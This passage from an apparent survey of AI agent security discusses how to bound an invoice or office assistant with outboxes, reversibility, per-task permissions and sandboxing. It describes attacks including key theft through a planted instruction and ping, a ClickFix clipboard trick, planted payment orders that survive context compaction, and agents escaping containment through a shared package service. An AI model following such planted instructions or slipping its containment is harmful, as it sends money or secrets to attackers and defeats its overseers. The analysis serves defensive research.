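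*Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system, which makes local changes in a separate copy and puts outgoing actions in an outbox. The system checks the whole sequence before releasing anything. For the invoice assistant, this check could reveal that two payments, each within the limits, are for the same delivery under different invoice numbers.

Reversing an action often means taking a second action that makes up for it. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach in agents to the Saga pattern, which database researchers described in 1987. For example, a refund makes up for a payment, but only if the recipient cooperates, which a thief won't do. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that payments and messages often can't literally be undone. Of the 435 works in that survey, only 27 offer any way to reverse an agent's actions.

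The best time to release an action is therefore just before waiting longer would cause harm, since cancelling it takes almost no effort until then. The firm could hold its payments until six in the evening and show the owner a single list, with each amount beside the matching order. Until six she can delete a wrong payment with one click, but after that she has to ask the recipient to return the money. Mail needs a shorter delay because suppliers are waiting for answers, though a contract can't be recalled once it has been sent.

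How easily someone can undo an action may also depend on what happens next. The bookkeeper can correct a false account in the register without losing money until the first payment goes to it. The rule that holds payments until the owner has phoned the supplier gives the bookkeeper time to make that correction before any money is sent.

The owner also has to decide what the layer does with the payments if she doesn't look at the list. If it releases them, nobody reviews them on days when she is busy, but if it cancels them, suppliers go unpaid whenever she is on holiday. She could let payments that match an open order go out at six and hold the rest until she reviews them. A payment for a false invoice with no matching order would then stay in the outbox until she returned.

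## Why general-purpose agents are hard to bound in advance

A supplier register, a daily limit and an outbox work for an assistant whose job can be described in one sentence. Most agents on sale have much broader jobs. Suppose the owner of the invoice firm expands her assistant's job three times.

### Three wider jobs

The first step is to extend the assistant's job to **all of accounting**, so that it also pays wages and taxes, keeps the ledger and sets up new suppliers. Wages for twelve employees at 3,000 euros each come to 36,000 euros on one day, so a single daily limit would have to rise to 41,000 euros. The owner does better to keep the 5,000-euro limit for suppliers and add a rule that wages must match a list she has signed. Because the assistant now sets up suppliers, she has to drop the rule that it never changes the register. She relies instead on the rule that holds payments to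 a new account until she has phoned the supplier. The guarantees still hold, but they require more rules and more of her time.

The next assistant does **any office work**. It negotiates with suppliers, books travel, drafts contracts and answers job applicants. Payments still go through the payment tool, so the daily limit holds, but it no longer caps the firm's losses. If the assistant writes "We accept your offer of 50,000 euros", the firm may owe the money. The assistant also has to write to people nobody has registered. If it reads contracts, personnel files and strangers' mail in one conversation, label creep soon stops it from sending anything without an exception.

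Finally, the owner gives the assistant a computer with a shell and a browser. If the browser has her bank login saved, the assistant can pay through the bank's website, and the layer's running total won't include those payments. If the computer can't reach the bank and has no credentials for it, the daily limit still holds.

| Guarantee | All of accounting | Any office work | Shell and browser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
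| Money goes only to registered payees, within the limits | Holds, with separate limits for wages and taxes | Holds for payments, but the firm can run up debts by mail | Empty if the browser can pay at the bank; otherwise holds |
| A document cannot add a step to the plan | Holds for routine work | Weak, because many letters contain the steps | Empty once the plan includes running whatever program a model writes after reading the document |
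| Contracts do not reach outsiders | Holds | Holds, at the price of many blocked mails or many exceptions | Holds only if labels or isolation cover every program the assistant starts |
| Programs reach only permitted files and addresses | Holds | Holds, with longer lists | Holds, but a browser needs so many addresses that the list excludes little |
| The layer's code applies the policy correctly | Holds | Holds | Holds, but the policy no longer excludes much |

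### Nobody knows yet which permissions the task needs

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on GitLab issue 745 "that we're done". The agent should be allowed to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but not to touch anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. This policy is easy to state, but nobody could have written it before the request arrived.

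Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, which doesn't require write access. The system could clear the conversation and derive a new policy, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned. If it keeps the conversation, the new policy may depend on text that strangers wrote.

Keeping the first request's policy for later requests does not work well either. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two tasks in a row, without any attack. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the first policy stayed in force, and in 41 of 60 when each request got a new policy. Some of the 19 failures with new policies may be the model's own mistakes.

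Even a fresh request often doesn't show which permissions the assistant will need. Suppose the owner asks why a customer hasn't paid. The answer may be in the ledger, the mailbox, the delivery records or the customer's own website, and the assistant has to look to find out which. The owner can permit all four at the start, which grants more access than the task turns out to need, or permit them one at a time and get a prompt at every step.

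### No developer has fixed the purpose

Ordinary software can be bounded in advance because somebody decided what it is for. On an Android phone, an app's developer picks permissions from a fixed set, and anyone with access to the code can analyse whether the app needs them. A torch app that requests access to the address book looks suspicious because its purpose is known. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed program to analyse, since one model can act as almost any program. There is only a user making a request, and that user may know nothing about security.

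Somebody or something has to translate the request into a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a correct translation as one where the words and the formal policy agree on every decision, in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because words like "sensitive" have no fixed meaning. According to the paper, how close a translation can come and how to bound the remaining difference are open problems.

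A narrow job makes the problem smaller because the owner can define terms like "trusted recipient" herself. For the invoice assistant, this meant the bookkeeper or a supplier in the register. In general office work, the right recipient may be an applicant, a landlord or a journalist, and changes from one letter to the next.

### One tool that permits almost everything

Suppose a layer has twelve tools, each with a careful rule, and the owner adds and permits a thirteenth, `run_command`. A command can read files, delete them and send mail through other programs. The twelve rules still apply to their own tools, but they no longer limit what the assistant can do, which is why Moon and Varshney want the list of actions kept narrow.

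A list of harmless commands doesn't solve this, as the attack through Snowflake's `cat` showed. Claude Code similarly used to ask for approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which hidden text in a code file made the agent read secret keys and then ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

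A browser, like a shell, makes an agent hard to bound in advance. Foerster and colleagues note that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site.

### Harm from permitted actions

In AI ClickFix, another of Christodorescu and colleagues' cases, an attacker sets up a web page with instructions for the agent to click a button, then open a terminal and paste. The click secretly copies a command to the clipboard. A general computer agent has to be able to click, open a terminal and paste, but together these actions let the attacker run any command on the machine.

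An enforcement layer can forbid a harmful sequence of tool calls only if somebody has thought of it, and many policy languages can't express such a rule. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies check a tool call and its arguments when the call is made, without regard to the order of events. Even with a more expressive language, somebody would still have to identify the harmful sequences. With 50 tools there are 50⁵ sequences of five calls, or about 312 million, and most of the harmful ones are harmful only in certain circumstances.

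Banning whole combinations of permissions is cruder, and it blocks legitimate work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested such bans on 600 invented office tasks for a company with six departments and 15 possible permissions. The bans came from the company's written policy. In three departments they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the agents' permissions, weighted by risk, but also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. For example, a rule against reading personnel files and then writing to outsiders would stop a bookkeeper from sending wage data to the tax adviser.

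The offer of 50,000 euros is harmful because of its wording, which the layer can't check. A set of fixed sentences would be enough for the invoice assistant, but not for an agent that has to negotiate.

### Authority over long runs

A general assistant may work for days, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text. When a conversation gets too long, the software around the agent has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This process, called *compaction*, causes problems for systems that derive an agent's permissions from what the user asked for.

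Such systems must distinguish the user's words from other text. Progent, for example, reads the latest message in the user's position. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and all of them put the model's summary in that position.

In the main example, a user asks a banking agent about the month's spending. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent refuses the payment because the user only asked a question. Then the conversation gets too long and is compacted into a summary, which lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. At the next request, the system treats the summary as the user's words and derives a policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker. Across 100 test cases with a small model as the summariser, 31 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent in place, compared with 33 without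 any protection.

Stronger models are better at flagging planted instructions, but they rarely flag planted data. When their summaries kept the attacker's account number from a planted instruction, they flagged it as suspicious in 219 of 220 cases. In another test, the user first gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which just stated a different account number. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, while policies derived from the user's own words never did.

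Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't solve this. Take any system that receives only text, with no record of who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts an account number from a genuine notice, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged notice. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where the right-hand side, the *total variation distance*, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if nobody could ever confuse them. Suppose it is 0.2. A system that accepts 95% of genuine notices must then accept at least 75% of forged ones.

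The remedy is to record authorship outside the text. When a user message arrives, the software attaches a code computed with a secret key. At compaction, it keeps the user's messages word for word. Before deriving a new policy, it checks every code and the number and order of the messages. If any check fails, the new policy permits nothing. The agent still reads the summary.

In 40 attacked runs with this design, no attack succeeded while the agent read the summary. With the summary outside the user's position, the agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 18 under the same arrangement without the check. It completed 27 without compaction, so the loss comes from the summary, not the protection. These runs replayed recorded sessions, and nobody has yet tested the design in a product.

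The same confusion can arise wherever software presents other text as the user's. Some products load a file of project instructions as a user message at the start of each session, and the agent may be able to edit that file. In Claude Code, when one agent delegates work to another, the first agent writes the second's first "user" message. Zhang's system deals with a related problem by keeping labels on messages between agents, so a secret keeps its label when an agent passes it on.

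These protections cover only what the user has said. If the owner tells the assistant to make the change requested in a letter, her instruction contains no account number. A system that relies only on her words can't approve the right account, and if it accepts the number in the letter, the theorem applies again. Such requests become more common as the assistant's job gets broader.

### Many narrow agents

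One alternative is to avoid building a general agent. The owner could leave the invoice assistant as it is and add separate agents for wages, travel and customer mail. Each would have a short list of tools, and rules specific enough to limit what it does.

This works for tasks that stay within one job. But the owner might say, "Find out why this customer hasn't paid, and offer instalments if our delivery was late." That task needs the ledger, the delivery records and the mailbox. Either a coordinator has the rights of all three agents, or the agents pass text to each other, which can include a hostile sentence.

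The agents also have to be very narrow. Noyan found that giving each agent only the permissions its department ever uses removed 27.9% of the permissions, again weighted by risk, compared with giving every agent every permission. A payroll agent would have far fewer permissions than an agent for the whole finance department, but a firm would need dozens of agents that narrow, and some tasks would fit none of them.

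### Permissions for each task

Noyan mainly proposes issuing permissions task by task. Before the agent starts, a small model uses the task description to predict which permissions the task needs. Anything outside the department's fixed list stays forbidden whatever the model predicts. Together the two measures removed 84.4% of the weighted permissions.

That figure also counts permissions the tasks needed. On the 100 test tasks, 21% lacked at least one permission they needed. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of the small model, 11% did, but the agent received almost twice as much unnecessary permission. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and reach a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten of the permissions it grants are necessary. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

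If the owner gives the assistant 50 tasks a day, a 21% rate means about ten requests for extra permission. That is far fewer than one prompt per action, but still enough for her to get used to saying yes. The tests also used tasks that were clearly described at the start, so they don't cover tasks that change direction halfway through, which are common in the work people want a general agent for.

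### A sealed environment with a narrow exit

The owner could also let the assistant do anything inside a container like the one for the spreadsheet, with a shell, a copy of the files it needs and no network. The assistant can send data out only by filling in a form with a supplier number and an amount, and the layer treats each completed form as a payment request.

With this arrangement, adding the shell does not weaken payment safety. A hijacked program can run any code inside the sealed environment, but it can only request payments to registered suppliers within the daily limit. The example shows that general computation does not itself weaken a guarantee. A shell is dangerous mainly because it usually comes with a wide choice of effects, which does weaken it. In that respect, the second widening, to mail with anyone about anything, is worse than a shell in a sealed environment.

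The design suits calculation, analysis and much programming, where the result can leave as a proposed change for someone to review. Programmers lose some convenience, and *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a way to measure that loss, called Boundary-Bench. It runs existing coding tasks under increasingly strict limits on network, files and privileges, without telling the agent, and compares success and cost with an unrestricted run.

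An agent's route out of containment has to be small, but in practice it often isn't. The package service through which OpenAI's agents escaped was a large general-purpose program that could send requests on their behalf. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to a gap in the boundary, rejecting some critics' conclusion that a capable enough model will escape from anything. The paper concedes, though, that such gaps are difficult to close when containment depends on large shared services.

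Browsing doesn't fit the design, because the browser has to send out an address even to read a page, and that address can contain a secret.

### Limits only on effects nobody can undo

The owner could list only the actions she can't reverse (payments, mail to outsiders, publication, and deletion of files that have no backup) instead of everything the assistant may do. The layer would check those strictly and let everything else run freely. Moon and Varshney argue that agents' worst failures, such as irreversible payments, destroyed files and stolen data, must all cross the boundary somewhere, so a layer can block them without understanding the plan behind them.

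This is the most promising of the four replies for a general agent, because the list of irreversible effects hardly grows as the job widens. Booking travel adds many new actions but only one or two new kinds of effect to the list. The rule also makes sense over long runs. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a payment went out, Zhang's system marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't automatically resend the payment.

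There are three difficulties. First, mail to outsiders is on the list, and it makes up a large part of office work. If the assistant writes 60 such mails a day and the owner spends a minute on each, that takes her an hour. Second, the layer has to recognise irreversible effects, which it can't do if it receives only a click. Third, small reversible errors can add up. The bookkeeper can correct any single ledger entry, but after a year of wrong entries, the firm may already have filed its tax return.

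### Do usefulness and guarantees conflict?

Some researchers think the conflict is inherent in general agents. Christodorescu and colleagues write that every policy for an agent has to trade performance against safety, because more access improves performance and less access is safer. Suppose an action is useful in one situation and harmful in another, and the layer can't distinguish the two. It has to either block the action in both, which prevents useful work, or allow it in both, which permits harm. People value a general agent because it can handle situations nobody foresaw, and nobody has given the layer a way to distinguish those situations.

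Results from command-line agents fit this view. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) compares several ways to decide which actions to block. Plain yes-or-no rules block many harmless actions even at settings that let many harmful ones through, and the paper calls such rules ineffective in practice. It proposes instead to calculate a risk for each action and block those above a threshold. This preserves more useful work but no longer guarantees that the harmful action never happens.

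Other researchers blame the design of current tools. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), about a widely known general-purpose agent, claims that least privilege preserves an agent's usefulness because it only prevents a task from giving the agent unlimited power. This is more a position than a finding, but there are also measurements on this side. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a system that checks a browser agent's messages to websites instead of its clicks and works with existing agents unchanged.

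Foerster and colleagues' experiments show how much design can matter. They took 60 computer tasks that a small open model, UI-TARS, could solve without protection. Under a fixed plan with generic instructions to the planner, it solved 4 of them at the first attempt. When the researchers taught the planner to check the screen before each action and to prepare for common surprises, it solved 25 with the same isolation. Across all 339 automatically scored tasks, it solved 60 without protection and 51 at the first attempt under a fixed plan. That comparison understates the loss from protection, because a stronger model wrote the plans. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which a better planner could help less, kept only 28% of its unprotected performance.

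The benchmark may also make fixed plans look better than they are. Foerster and colleagues say many of its tasks hardly depend on what the agent reads while doing them. The remedy for browsers doesn't work for the rest of the computer, because desktop programs and system dialogs send no comparable messages that a layer could check.

The two views differ less than they seem to. The argument for an inherent conflict assumes a layer that can't distinguish a useful case from a harmful one, but better tools can often supply the missing information. They can show the layer a payment instead of a series of clicks, or mark a summary so that it isn't mistaken for the user's own words. OpenAI made the second kind of change to Codex in October 2026. Fei and colleagues then rewrote a summary so that it falsely contained a payment order from the user. The older version of Codex's reviewing model approved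 the payment in 5 of 33 trials, and the newer version in none. Much of the usefulness agents lose under strict rules today is probably due to design, and engineers can recover it.

They can't recover all of it. For example, if an unknown firm sends a bill for repairs to the office roof, the layer can't determine from the messages passing through it whether anyone did the repairs.
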